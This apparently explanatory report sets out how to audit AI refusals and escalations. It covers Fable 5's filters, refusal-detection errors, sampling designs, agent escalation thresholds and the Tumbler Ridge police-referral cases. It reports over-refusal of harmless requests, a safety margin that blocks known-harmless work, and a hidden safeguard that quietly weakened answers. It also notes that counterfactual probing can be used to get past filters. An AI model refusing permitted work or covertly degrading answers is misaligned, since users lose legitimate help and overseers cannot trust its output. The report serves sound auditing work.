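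A filter may have several parts. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-part filter on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, in which a probe checks the model's internal state on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which classifies the text. The filter blocks a harmless request only if both parts flag it, but a harmful request can get through if either part misses it. The auditor should record which part made the mistake.

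Anthropic says the filters on Claude Fable 5 check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories. A user can therefore trigger a block with text somebody else wrote. An auditor who sees only the user's message may find nothing in it to explain the refusal.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train rival models on its answers. Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. The company said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

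Anthropic said the filters would catch some harmless requests, and gave two reasons for accepting this. It wanted to release the model quickly, and narrower filters would have taken longer to build. It also argued that a question from a security professional or a biologist can be just as useful to an attacker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the cybersecurity filters have a "safety margin", which means they block some requests that the company knows are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier model.

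Complaints began within hours. Goldman reports that even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". The angriest complaints were about the hidden safeguard that weakened answers about AI development. Anthropic had disclosed it in a 319-page safety document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's reasons for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so the company has to make it robust, which takes time. It can aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said users should know which safeguards exist and why. It promised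 that flagged requests would switch visibly to Opus 4.8 and developers would get a reason. In the rest of its statement, reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company warned that a visible safeguard is easier to work around, so users would see more false positives until the filters improved.

By the company's account, an auditor who counted only false positives would have preferred the hidden safeguard. Outsiders would also have struggled to count its effects. If 0.03% of traffic means 0.03% of requests, a random sample of 2,000 requests would contain 0.6 affected answers on average, and a deliberately weakened answer can look like an ordinary bad one.

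Later changes both raised and lowered the number of refusals. On June 12 the US government restricted access to the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone until July 1 and trained a new filter, which blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

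In August, Anthropic loosened its biology filter. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the filter. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests were switched to another model.

That drop alone doesn't prove that the filter became more accurate, because a more lenient filter would also block less. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no miss rate. The update also changed what counts as a mistake. At launch the company meant to block almost all biology questions, so blocking a question about a lab result was intended in June but would be a false positive after the update. An auditor therefore has to score each decision against the policy in force when it was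 made.

Under the current policy for Fable 5 and 5.1, users see a notice when the model switches, and a label shows which model answered. If they turn switching off, a block pauses the conversation until they edit the message or send it to another model. They can also report a block they think is mistaken. Developers who use the API have to set up switching themselves.

Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, namely those flagged for biology, AI development or attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It says this discourages people from attacking the safeguards at scale. It chose these categories because they produce few false positives, but its developer guide says they have low "volumes" of false positives, while its help page says they have the lowest "rates". A category can have a low volume just because few people ask about the subject.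 An independent audit would help settle whether users are being charged for requests that were blocked by mistake.

### What a session rate leaves out

The figure of less than 5% counts sessions, and a session can contain many requests. If each session has 20 requests and the filter blocks 0.25% of requests at random, about 4.9% of sessions will include a block. A company could therefore report the same filter's block rate as about 5% or 0.25%, depending on whether it counts sessions or requests. The figure also counts intended and mistaken blocks together, and it doesn't measure how many harmful requests got through.

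An average also hides differences between users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from outside testers of Fable 5. Artificial Analysis saw the model switch on about 8% of its tasks. Testers reported refusals on about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks. Vals AI reported a rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

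How the testers treated refusals also changed the scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. Counting those refusals as failures reduced the score to 55.56%. On the overall Vals index, the same choice changed the score by only 0.22 points, because few of its questions triggered the filters.

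Some testers also had to work out which model had answered. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch between models in a separate log, not in the answer, so a tester who read only the answers could mistake the older model's work for Fable 5's.

### Recognizing a refusal

When a refusal exists only as text, auditors often search for words that suggest one. Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026), in *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, checked how well this had worked in their own earlier experiments. They had added safety measures to eight openly available models that process images and text. One was an instruction to consider whether a request was harmful, illegal or unethical before answering. Their program counted a response as a refusal if it contained words such as "harmful" or "unethical".

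The program flagged 7,532 of 28,000 responses to harmless questions as refusals. An AI judge read all but a few of the flagged responses and a sample of the others, and put the total number of real refusals at about 138. The program's count was almost 55 times that. Most of the false alarms came from models that followed the instruction, wrote that the request was "not harmful, illegal, or unethical", and then answered it.

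The error would also have spoiled any comparison between safety measures. A measure that makes a model mention harm more often appears to cause more refusals, even if the model answers every question. The program also missed some real refusals, because 27 of 31 fixed refusal messages from the system contained none of the words it searched for.

Refusals can also vanish from an audit altogether. Researchers who test models for bias often discard refusals before scoring, because "I can't assist with that" contains little to score. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, examined what this removes. They asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions, in situations such as renting a room or applying for housing assistance. Only Llama 3.1 refused, and it refused North Korean prompts far more often:

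| Type of question | North Korean prompts refused | American prompts refused | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| How would you feel about this person? | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 |
| What should be done in this case? | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 |

An audit that discarded these 154 refusals would miss the gap. Including them didn't help, because the seven methods score one response at a time, and a polite refusal usually looks unbiased. Several methods showed a smaller difference between the nationalities when the refusals were included. One list of offensive words seemed to detect the gap, but only because it contained "can", which the software had split off from "can't".

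A mismatched apostrophe could also have hidden much of the gap. Llama used a curly apostrophe in 20 of its refusals of North Korean prompts, so a search for "can't" with a straight one missed them all. Without a correction, the second ratio would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates for each group alongside the bias in the answers that remain. They also want a separate category for responses that begin with a disclaimer and then answer. Their evidence of unequal refusals comes from one small model, which may have been reacting to sanctions on North Korea. But the scoring problem would arise with any model that refuses one group more often.

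The researchers behind *You Shouldn't Have Asked* sorted refusals by the reasons given. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models in a study from August 2026. The models complied at least partly in 21% of cases and wrote a refusal in 77%. A filter blocked the other 2%, which the researchers left out because there was no reply to classify. The written refusals gave these reasons:

| Reason for refusing | Share of refusals |
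|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or wrong | 70% |
| None | 23% |
| The model's rules or policies forbid it | 6% |
| The model isn't able to do it | 1% |

About 570 refusals gave no reason, including most refusals from GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. Only 6% of the explanations mentioned a rule, so few would let an auditor look one up. Every prompt was harmful, so the study can't measure over-refusal.

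Outsiders can also track refusals by repeating the same requests over time. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, regularly asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 topics. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. The researchers also found changes that the companies had not announced, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refusing much more text about Israel from August 2025. Because the text stayed the same, the increase couldn't have come from a change in what users were asking. But few people ask a chatbot to recite Wikipedia, so these rates don't show how often ordinary users are refused.

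### Stage one: estimating the errors

An auditor with access to a company's logs can estimate both kinds of error and then examine the reasons. Suppose an AI service received 1,000,000 requests last month and refused 50,000. The auditor counts both written refusals and filter blocks and separately lists cases where a weaker model answered.

The auditor draws 400 refused requests and 2,000 answered ones at random and mixes them together. Reviewers see each request with everything the system read and the policy in force at the time, and they judge whether the service should have answered. The auditor hides the service's decision because reviewers who knew it had refused might look harder for a danger.

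| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Sample | 400 | 2,000 |
| Wrong decisions in the sample | 120 (30%) | 4 (0.2%) |
| Estimated wrong decisions overall | 15,000 | 1,900 |
| 95% confidence interval | 12,750 to 17,250 | 500 to 4,900 |

The 30% is accurate to within about 4.5 percentage points. The estimate of harmful requests that got through is much less certain because it depends on four cases. The top of its interval is more than nine times the bottom. To estimate it with the same relative precision as the number of wrongful refusals, the auditor would have to review about 85,000 answered requests.

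The auditor can now calculate the two error rates:

- False positive rate = 15,000 ÷ (15,000 + 948,100) = 1.6%
- False negative rate = 1,900 ÷ (1,900 + 35,000) = 5.1%

The second rate could be from about 1.5% to 12%. The first can be presented in two ways, because a company could truthfully say that it refuses only 1.6% of legitimate requests, while a critic could say that 30% of its refusals are wrong. The auditor should publish both percentages.

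Reviewers' mistakes matter most among the answered requests. If reviewers wrongly rejected one acceptable answer in 500, a sample of 2,000 would produce four false cases. A second reviewer should check those four without knowing the first verdict.

The auditor can find more misses by sampling heavily from answered requests that the filter scored just below its threshold, but must then weight the results to match the full traffic. This won't find harmful requests that the filter scored as perfectly safe, so the auditor still needs a random sample of the rest.

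### Stage two: scoring the reasons

From the 30%, the developer knows how many refusals were wrong but not why. The auditor therefore puts all 400 sampled refusals through four checks, in order, and records the first check each refusal fails.

| Check | Example of a failure | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Does the refusal cite a policy clause? | A user asks how to remove a program that records keystrokes, and the model says only "I can't help with that" | Train the model to name the rule, or have the filter record it |
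| Are the facts right? | The model says the user wants to install the program | The system's access to the conversation, or how well it interprets what it reads |
| Does the clause apply, allowing for exceptions? | The model cites a ban on creating malware | The wording of the rule, or the training examples of permitted requests |
| Does the reason pass a counterfactual test? | The model refuses to help a user spy on a partner's typing, and cites secret surveillance, but also refuses when the user wants to record their own | Training examples that share the same words but differ in purpose |

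A filter's category is usually too broad to count as a clause. "Cyber", for example, could cover both creating and removing malware. The auditor therefore needs the internal record of each filter block. If that record names no rule, the block fails the first check, even if it was correct.

Suppose the 400 refusals divide like this:

| First check failed | Correctly refused | Should have been answered |
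|---|---|---|
| No clause cited | 60 | 25 |
| Facts wrong | 10 | 40 |
| Clause doesn't apply | 10 | 55 |
| Counterfactual test failed | 50 | 0 |
| None | 150 | 0 |
| Total | 280 | 120 |

Misapplied clauses cause the largest group of wrongful refusals. Each refusal in the sample represents 125 overall, so better rules or training examples could prevent up to about 6,900 wrongful refusals a month. Changing the threshold would be a poor remedy because it would also let through some requests the system now refuses correctly.

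Every refusal that reaches the fourth check is correct, because its facts are right and the clause applies. The fourth check finds 50 of these for which the stated reason made no difference. A rate audit would count them as successes, but like gatekeeper C's refusals, they may become mistakes when the requests change.

In the 10 correct refusals that cite the wrong clause, another clause forbids the request, so the developer should keep the decision and correct the explanation.

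The fourth check is the most expensive. In this example 200 refusals reach it, and if each needs three versions of the request, run 20 times each, the auditor has to run the system 12,000 times. If that costs too much, the auditor can test a random subset of the refusals.

### When people dispute the policy

The example assumes that the reviewers know what the policy requires. Anthropic's safety margin makes this difficult, since the company deliberately blocks some requests it believes are harmless. Suppose 90 of the 280 correct refusals fell within that margin. Measured against what the company meant to block, 30% of refusals are still wrong. If a service should refuse only dangerous requests, then 210 of the 400 refusals are wrong, or 52.5%.

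Reviewers should therefore judge two things about each request: whether the operator's policy called for a refusal, and whether answering would have posed a real risk. The auditor can then report separately how many requests were refused only because of the safety margin, here about 11,250 a month, so that outsiders can see what they are being asked to accept. The margin may still be worth having, since preventing one serious biological attack would justify annoying a great many users. But the company would have to show that a narrower filter would miss dangerous requests that the current one catches.

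### Privacy

Reviewers have to read what people wrote to the service, which may include medical details or company secrets. Most of the people whose privacy this invades did nothing wrong, since reviewers had to read 1,996 other requests to find four harmful ones.

Keeping traffic to audit refusals can drive some users away. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and partly to identify false positives. It says it logs every time a person looks at the data, doesn't train models on it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test with secret questions, nevertheless declined to run its verified evaluations under these terms.

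An auditor has to sample such logs before the company deletes them. Reviewers can read them on the company's computers, with names and account details removed, and take away only their scores. Rewriting the requests to disguise the users would protect privacy better, but it could remove the words that caused the refusal.

### AI judges

An AI judge could read 85,000 answered requests, which few auditors could pay people to do. However, at the estimated rate of 0.2%, only about 170 of those requests should have been refused. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable answers would raise about 850 false alarms.

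Judges can also be inconsistent on the rare cases an auditor is looking for. Nutfullin and colleagues had their AI judge label 580 responses twice. The labels matched 95.3% of the time, but the reported figures imply that the judge called a response a refusal both times in only three cases and gave different labels in 27.

The results were better when refusals were common. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched people's labels in 95 of 100 cases on whether a model had complied, and in 72 of 77 on the reason for refusing. It also refused to classify about 0.5% of the responses in the full study, so an audit that uses a model to label responses can lose some cases.

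A sensible compromise is to let the AI judge screen the requests and have people check everything it flags, along with a random sample of what it passes. The sample lets the auditor estimate how often the judge misses something. The judge should come from a different company than the system under audit, because related models may share misunderstandings.

### Full reasons for the auditor, short ones for the user

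Detailed reasons can help people get around a safeguard. The auditor's counterfactual test, which changes a few words to see whether the refusal disappears, is also a way to attack one. Anthropic's argument that people can probe visible safeguards is therefore a good reason to withhold some details.

The risk of helping attackers doesn't justify withholding all explanation of a refusal. Attackers can learn a lot just from which requests get through, and an honest user who gets no explanation doesn't know whether to rephrase the request, remove a file or appeal. The filter's score is probably the most dangerous detail to reveal, because an attacker could use it to check after each attempt whether the last change had helped.

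| Information | User | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Who refused | The model or a filter | The exact version of each |
| Rule | A plain description, such as "creating malware" | The full clause and any internal guidance |
| Cause | The user's message, a file or a search result | The exact passage, with its context |
| Score and threshold | No | Yes |
| Results of counterfactual tests | No | Yes |
| What to do next | How to rephrase, switch models or appeal | How the company handled earlier appeals |

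Anthropic's notices provide part of the user's column. Users learn that the model switched and which model answered, and developers usually get a category as well. Users would also benefit from knowing when an attached file caused the block.

The short reason has to be true as well as safe to reveal. If the internal record shows that a file triggered the biology filter, the user shouldn't be told that they asked for something dangerous. An auditor can compare the short reason with the internal record for each of the 400 sampled refusals and count how often they conflict. The auditor can then publish that rate and the totals for each of the four checks without revealing the requests or the wording that got past the filter.

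## How to audit AI escalation decisions

Sometimes a gatekeeper should let somebody else decide what to do with a request instead of answering or refusing it. Escalation means passing a case from an automated system to a person, or from a company to an outside authority. An AI agent that pays invoices might ask an employee about one it can't read, and an AI company might tell the police that a user is threatening to kill someone. Asking the employee helps finish a task the user wants done, but a police report can lead to the user's arrest.

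In both settings, the most serious error may be failing to pass a case on. Auditors can't detect this error by counting escalations, because an agent that escalates 50 tasks a day may have picked the right 50 or missed the one that mattered most.

### When an agent should hand over a task

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) treats the agent's choice as a comparison of losses. Acting loses nothing if the agent is right, while escalating always takes up a person's time.

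- Expected cost of acting = chance of error × cost of an error
- Cost of escalating = cost of the person's time

The agent should escalate when acting alone would cost more on average than asking an employee. Suppose it has a 10% chance of getting an invoice wrong, an error costs 100 and the employee's time costs 5. Acting alone costs 10% × 100 = 10 on average, so the agent should ask. The two costs are equal when the chance of error is 5/100 = 5%, so the agent should act alone only if it is more than 95% likely to be right.

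The rule works only if the agent estimates its chance of error accurately. If it estimates 3% when the true figure is 10%, it will act, and the operator will lose an extra 5 on average. Too much caution does less harm in this example, because handing over a task the agent was certain to get right loses 5, while acting on one it was certain to get wrong loses 95 more than handing it over.

The rule also assumes that the employee gets the answer right. That holds in the study because the correct answer is whatever the human would have chosen. In an office, an employee might get 6% of these invoices wrong. Escalating would then cost 5 + 6 = 11 on average, so the agent should go ahead on its own.

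### Each model has its own threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether people labeled a Wikipedia comment toxic. They told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be, had it make the prediction, and asked whether it would act or escalate. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

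OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or escalate when a prediction had a 53% chance of being right. For its GPT-5-nano, the level was 91%. If a prediction was 80% likely to be right, GPT-5-mini would usually act on it and GPT-5-nano would usually escalate. Two other models would have escalated more than half the time even with perfect accuracy. Size didn't predict how cautious a model was, so an operator has to test each one.

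The researchers also withheld the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalations. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was as much as 38 percentage points too low on loans and as much as 27 too high on toxic comments. The measure is indirect, since a model may escalate for reasons other than a low estimate of its accuracy.

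Telling a model the costs helped most when it could also reason at length. The table shows how often two models made the cheaper choice when an error cost four times as much as escalating:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost calculation worked better still. The model then made the lower-cost choice almost every time, even on a type of decision that was not in its training. But when the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, its score fell to about 84% because it made up its own figures. It had learned to do the arithmetic but not to estimate how often it was wrong, which is harder.

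### Checking the tasks an agent kept

An auditor can check an agent's judgment by having people redo a random sample of the tasks it completed alone. The average error rate is not enough. Suppose the agent keeps 9,000 invoices, and the costs are the same as before:

| | Invoices kept | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 8,000 | 160 | 2% |
| Foreign | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Total | 9,000 | 360 | 4% |

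The agent should have handed over the foreign invoices, because its errors on them cost 20,000 and handing them all over would have cost 5,000. An auditor who checked only the overall error rate would miss this, because that rate is below the 5% threshold. The auditor should therefore compare error rates with the threshold separately for each type of task. The auditor should also sample the tasks the agent did hand over, to see how many it would have got right.

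### What happens after the handover

A handover can come at the wrong time or go to someone who does little with it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in August 2024 on Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. For 302 of the workers, an AI agent handled standard questions while they supervised it and took over when necessary. The other 345 handled every chat themselves.

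The agent shortened chats and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same problem within a week. But customers gave substantially lower ratings to the types of chat it handled.

The results depended on why a person had taken over. When software escalated a chat because the problem was beyond the agent's abilities, workers' help preserved the quality of service. Their help was less effective when the software escalated because the customer was already frustrated. In those chats, workers sent fewer messages and were less active in asking for information and offering solutions. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative, before the customer got angry, did better.

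Alibaba randomly assigned workers to the AI system, but it did not randomly assign chats to different kinds of escalation. Angry customers might have given low ratings whatever the worker did, and only 17% of all chats were rated. Pay may also have mattered, because workers earned a quality bonus only on chats the AI agent could not handle. The finding that workers put in less effort is still a good reason for an auditor to record when each handover happened and what the person did next, because an auditor who only counts escalations would count a late, halfhearted intervention as a success.

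### The account OpenAI didn't report

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar shot eight people dead in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26 (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025 an automated system flagged the account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not report it, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

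OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring accounts to cover users who may be about to commit violence but haven't discussed a target, a weapon or a time in a chat. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account under the new criteria if it were discovered today. The letter also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released her name.

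O'Leary says work on the new criteria began "several months" before the letter, so probably before the shooting. An auditor would want to know whether anyone then applied the criteria to accounts the company had already banned. A company that lowers its threshold should review the most worrying of its old cases again, and the letter doesn't mention such a review.

The stated reason for not reporting the account may be sound under the June 2025 criteria. But an auditor can't tell from the letter whether it was the actual reason, because O'Leary wrote the letter after the shooting, and a reason given afterward is weak evidence of why somebody made a decision. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports the province's allegation that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police. If they did, the June 2025 notes should record who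 disagreed and why the leaders overruled them.

### Where to set the threshold

The cost rule for invoices is hard to apply to police reports. With invoices, one operator pays for both the errors and the employee's time, but a missed attack harms strangers and a needless report harms the user. A company that counted only its staff time as the cost of a report would report far too many people.

The privacy case for a high threshold starts from how rare attackers are. Suppose an AI company flags 100,000 accounts a year for violent content, and 20 of those users will go on to attack someone:

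| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts reported | 500 | 10,000 |
| Future attackers reported | 8 | 16 |
| Other people reported | 492 | 9,984 |
| Future attackers missed | 12 | 4 |

With the lower threshold, the police hear about eight more attackers, but also about 9,492 more people who would not have attacked anyone. That is almost 1,200 such people for each extra attacker. If the police could stop only a quarter of the attackers they heard about, the figure would be more than 4,700 for each extra attack prevented.

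Many of those people would have been writing fiction, asking about the news or venting. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), people use ChatGPT in all these ways, and trained staff read flagged chats in context because software can miss what a user intends. If users feared a visit from the police, some would stop confiding in a chatbot, including some who might have accepted advice to get help. Police might also overlook a serious report among thousands of weak ones.

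The safety argument for a lower threshold is that a company sees only part of the danger. A user may never type a plan, and the police may know about weapons or earlier threats that make an ambiguous chat alarming. A ban also does little to stop a violent person. It may stop the company from seeing what the user is planning, and in this case the shooter had another account.

Tumbler Ridge is strong evidence that a company should not wait for a user to spell out a plan before escalating. It is much weaker evidence about how low the escalation threshold should be, because that depends on how many harmless users wrote similar things. Companies also have options short of calling the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

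### The lawsuits

Victims and their families have sued OpenAI in the United States. In September, 30 new plaintiffs brought the total to 37 claims against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Later that month the province filed its own suit in a California federal court.

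OpenAI filed dozens of motions in September to have the cases dismissed (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In November it argued that conversations with AI deserve the same free speech protection as books and video games, and asked the judge to keep the chat records sealed (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that it failed to keep them secret.

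The logs should help outsiders judge whether reviewers missed something obvious. But readers will already know that the user went on to hurt someone. They will also have little to compare the logs with, because nobody will publish the chats of users who wrote similar things and hurt no one.

### Two hundred referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not say:

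- which countries or agencies received them
- how many concerned threats to specific people
- how many led to arrests or charges
- how the total compared with earlier quarters
- how many users or conversations it had examined

The number of users OpenAI reported doesn't show how well it decided whom to report. If 400 users should have been reported, OpenAI missed at least half of them. If only 50 should have been, at least three-quarters of its reports were unnecessary. A higher number next quarter could result from an increase in dangerous users, better detection or a lower threshold for reporting.

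OpenAI linked two news reports as examples, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI about the farmer, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's government. The police held him for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic tag. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

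If the 54 days were continuous, his detention began around June 20, so the referral came before the third quarter and isn't one of the 200. The case still suggests that an auditor should check whether the police get enough of a conversation to understand it.

OpenAI already publishes counts of other reports on its *Trust & transparency* page, which lists 126,597 child safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse, in the first half of 2026. That total is hard to compare with a count of reports about future violence. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material, which a reviewer can often recognize from the file itself, while a report about future violence requires a prediction.

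OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. It will explain how the company trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and other safety problems, with anonymized examples and "relevant data". OpenAI has not committed to publishing particular figures, such as referrals by country or the number of banned accounts.

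The report should also cover a new kind of decision, ending chats automatically. ChatGPT will be able to do this if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if it happens repeatedly. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no figures for ended chats, bans or pauses. Ending a chat early could prevent harm, but it also gives reviewers less text to use in judging whether the user is dangerous.

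### Anthropic's two known reports

Anthropic has reported at least two users to the police for threats of violence. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes both cases. In August a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. The company reported him to the San Francisco police and banned his account. The man said he had been joking, and as of September 4 the police had not arrested him.

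Six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and the next night she told it she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, people reviewed them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

Both users named a target and mentioned a gun, so even a company with a high threshold for reporting might have reported them. The cases are therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic does when a threat is vague, as it may have been in Tumbler Ridge. Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to someone. Brinsa found no published account of who decides, how quickly or by what standard.

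An auditor should separately check how quickly Anthropic reports threats. The San Francisco user wrote on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic contacted the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, which was a long delay if the threat was real. Because the targets were Anthropic's own staff, the auditor should compare that delay with the time Anthropic takes to report threats against strangers.

Asking a chatbot how its escalation decisions are made doesn't help. Brinsa describes a study in which researchers asked several models who decides to involve the police. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it didn't know Anthropic's thresholds for review. ERNIE 5.0, from the Chinese company Baidu, said that human moderators review threats of violence in real time. But under the English-language terms for a preview of the ERNIE chatbot, the operator isn't required to review anything.

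### Why random samples miss rare cases

The obvious way to look for missed threats is to read a random sample of conversations that the company didn't report. Suppose there are ten million of them, and an auditor reads 1,000 and finds no misses. If 0.3% of all the conversations were misses, a sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time:

- 99.7% multiplied by itself 1,000 times ≈ 5%

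If a sample contains no missed threats, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 0.3%. Since 0.3% of ten million is 30,000, the system could have missed thousands of threats or none.

Enlarging the sample lowers the upper limit on misses slowly. To bring it down from 30,000 to 100, the auditor would have to read 300,000 conversations and find no misses. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours and expose many people's private conversations. If there were ten misses in total, the original sample of 1,000 would have had a 0.1% chance of including at least one.

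The two-stage design for refusals would have this problem too, because it estimates misses from a random sample of answered requests. It can work at a miss rate of 0.2%, but dangerous users whom a company fails to report are probably far rarer than that.

### Reviewing the cases that came close

An auditor can learn much more from cases already flagged as suspicious. OpenAI says its software flags accounts, and trained staff then dismiss the case, ban the user or send the case for deeper investigation. Cases that show an imminent and credible risk go to the police. The auditor should review every police referral, every deeper investigation that ended without one, and a large sample of the other flagged cases.

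Suppose a company made 200 referrals last quarter and flagged 19,800 other accounts:

| Where the case ended | Cases | Reviewed | Reviewers would refer | Estimate for all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police referral | 200 | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Deeper investigation, no referral | 800 | 800 | 24 | 24 |
| Ban after first review | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 20 |
| Dismissal after first review | 15,000 | 1,500 | 1 | 10 |

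The reviewers would have made about 204 referrals. The company made 150 of those, or 74%, along with 50 that the reviewers thought were needless. The auditor had to read only 3,500 of the 300,000 cases.

The total is still uncertain because the estimate of 10 for dismissed cases depends on a single find, and the true number could be over 50. The 24 are more useful because the auditor has read all 800 files and can see what went wrong in each of the 24. If most of those users described a weapon but no date, for example, the company may still be demanding too explicit a plan.

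These figures leave out dangerous users whom the software never flagged. The auditor can look for some of them by sampling accounts that scored just below the flagging threshold, and can insert invented threats to test whether the software catches them. When the police name an attacker, the company can also search for that person's accounts, as OpenAI did after Tumbler Ridge, and record whether it had flagged them. Because such cases are rare, several companies may need to pool their results.

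The auditor should also count flagged cases that nobody read in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. A company could have an excellent threshold and still miss an attack because the case was waiting in a queue.

### Judging without hindsight

People who know that something happened tend to think it was easier to predict than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A reviewer who reads the Tumbler Ridge chats today will probably see warnings in every violent remark. Conversely, if the police visit a user and find nothing, a reviewer may call the report needless even though the threat looked serious when the company read it.

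Reviewers should see each file as it stood on the day of the decision, without knowing what the company decided or what the user did later. To test the Tumbler Ridge decision, an auditor could mix that user's file with 99 others that OpenAI reviewed for violence around the same time, and ask reviewers which ones they would report. If they picked it and four others, OpenAI's staff probably missed something distinctive. If they picked it and 60 others, a threshold low enough to catch this user would also mean reporting most of the rest.

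Some reviewers will recognize a famous case even without the name. The auditor should ask reviewers afterward whether they recognized the case, and set aside the answers of anyone who did.

The company's own reasons must also date from before the outcome. For every flagged case that reaches a person, the file should record:

- what the reviewer read, and when
- which of the criteria for a referral the case met and which it didn't
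- what further evidence would have led to a referral
- whether anyone disagreed, and who made the final decision

A note such as "no imminent risk" would fit almost any unreported case. An auditor can compare a more specific note, such as "Describes wanting to hurt classmates, names no one, no sign of a weapon", with the chat. The next reviewer can also use it to see what to look for if the same user comes back.

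### Following up

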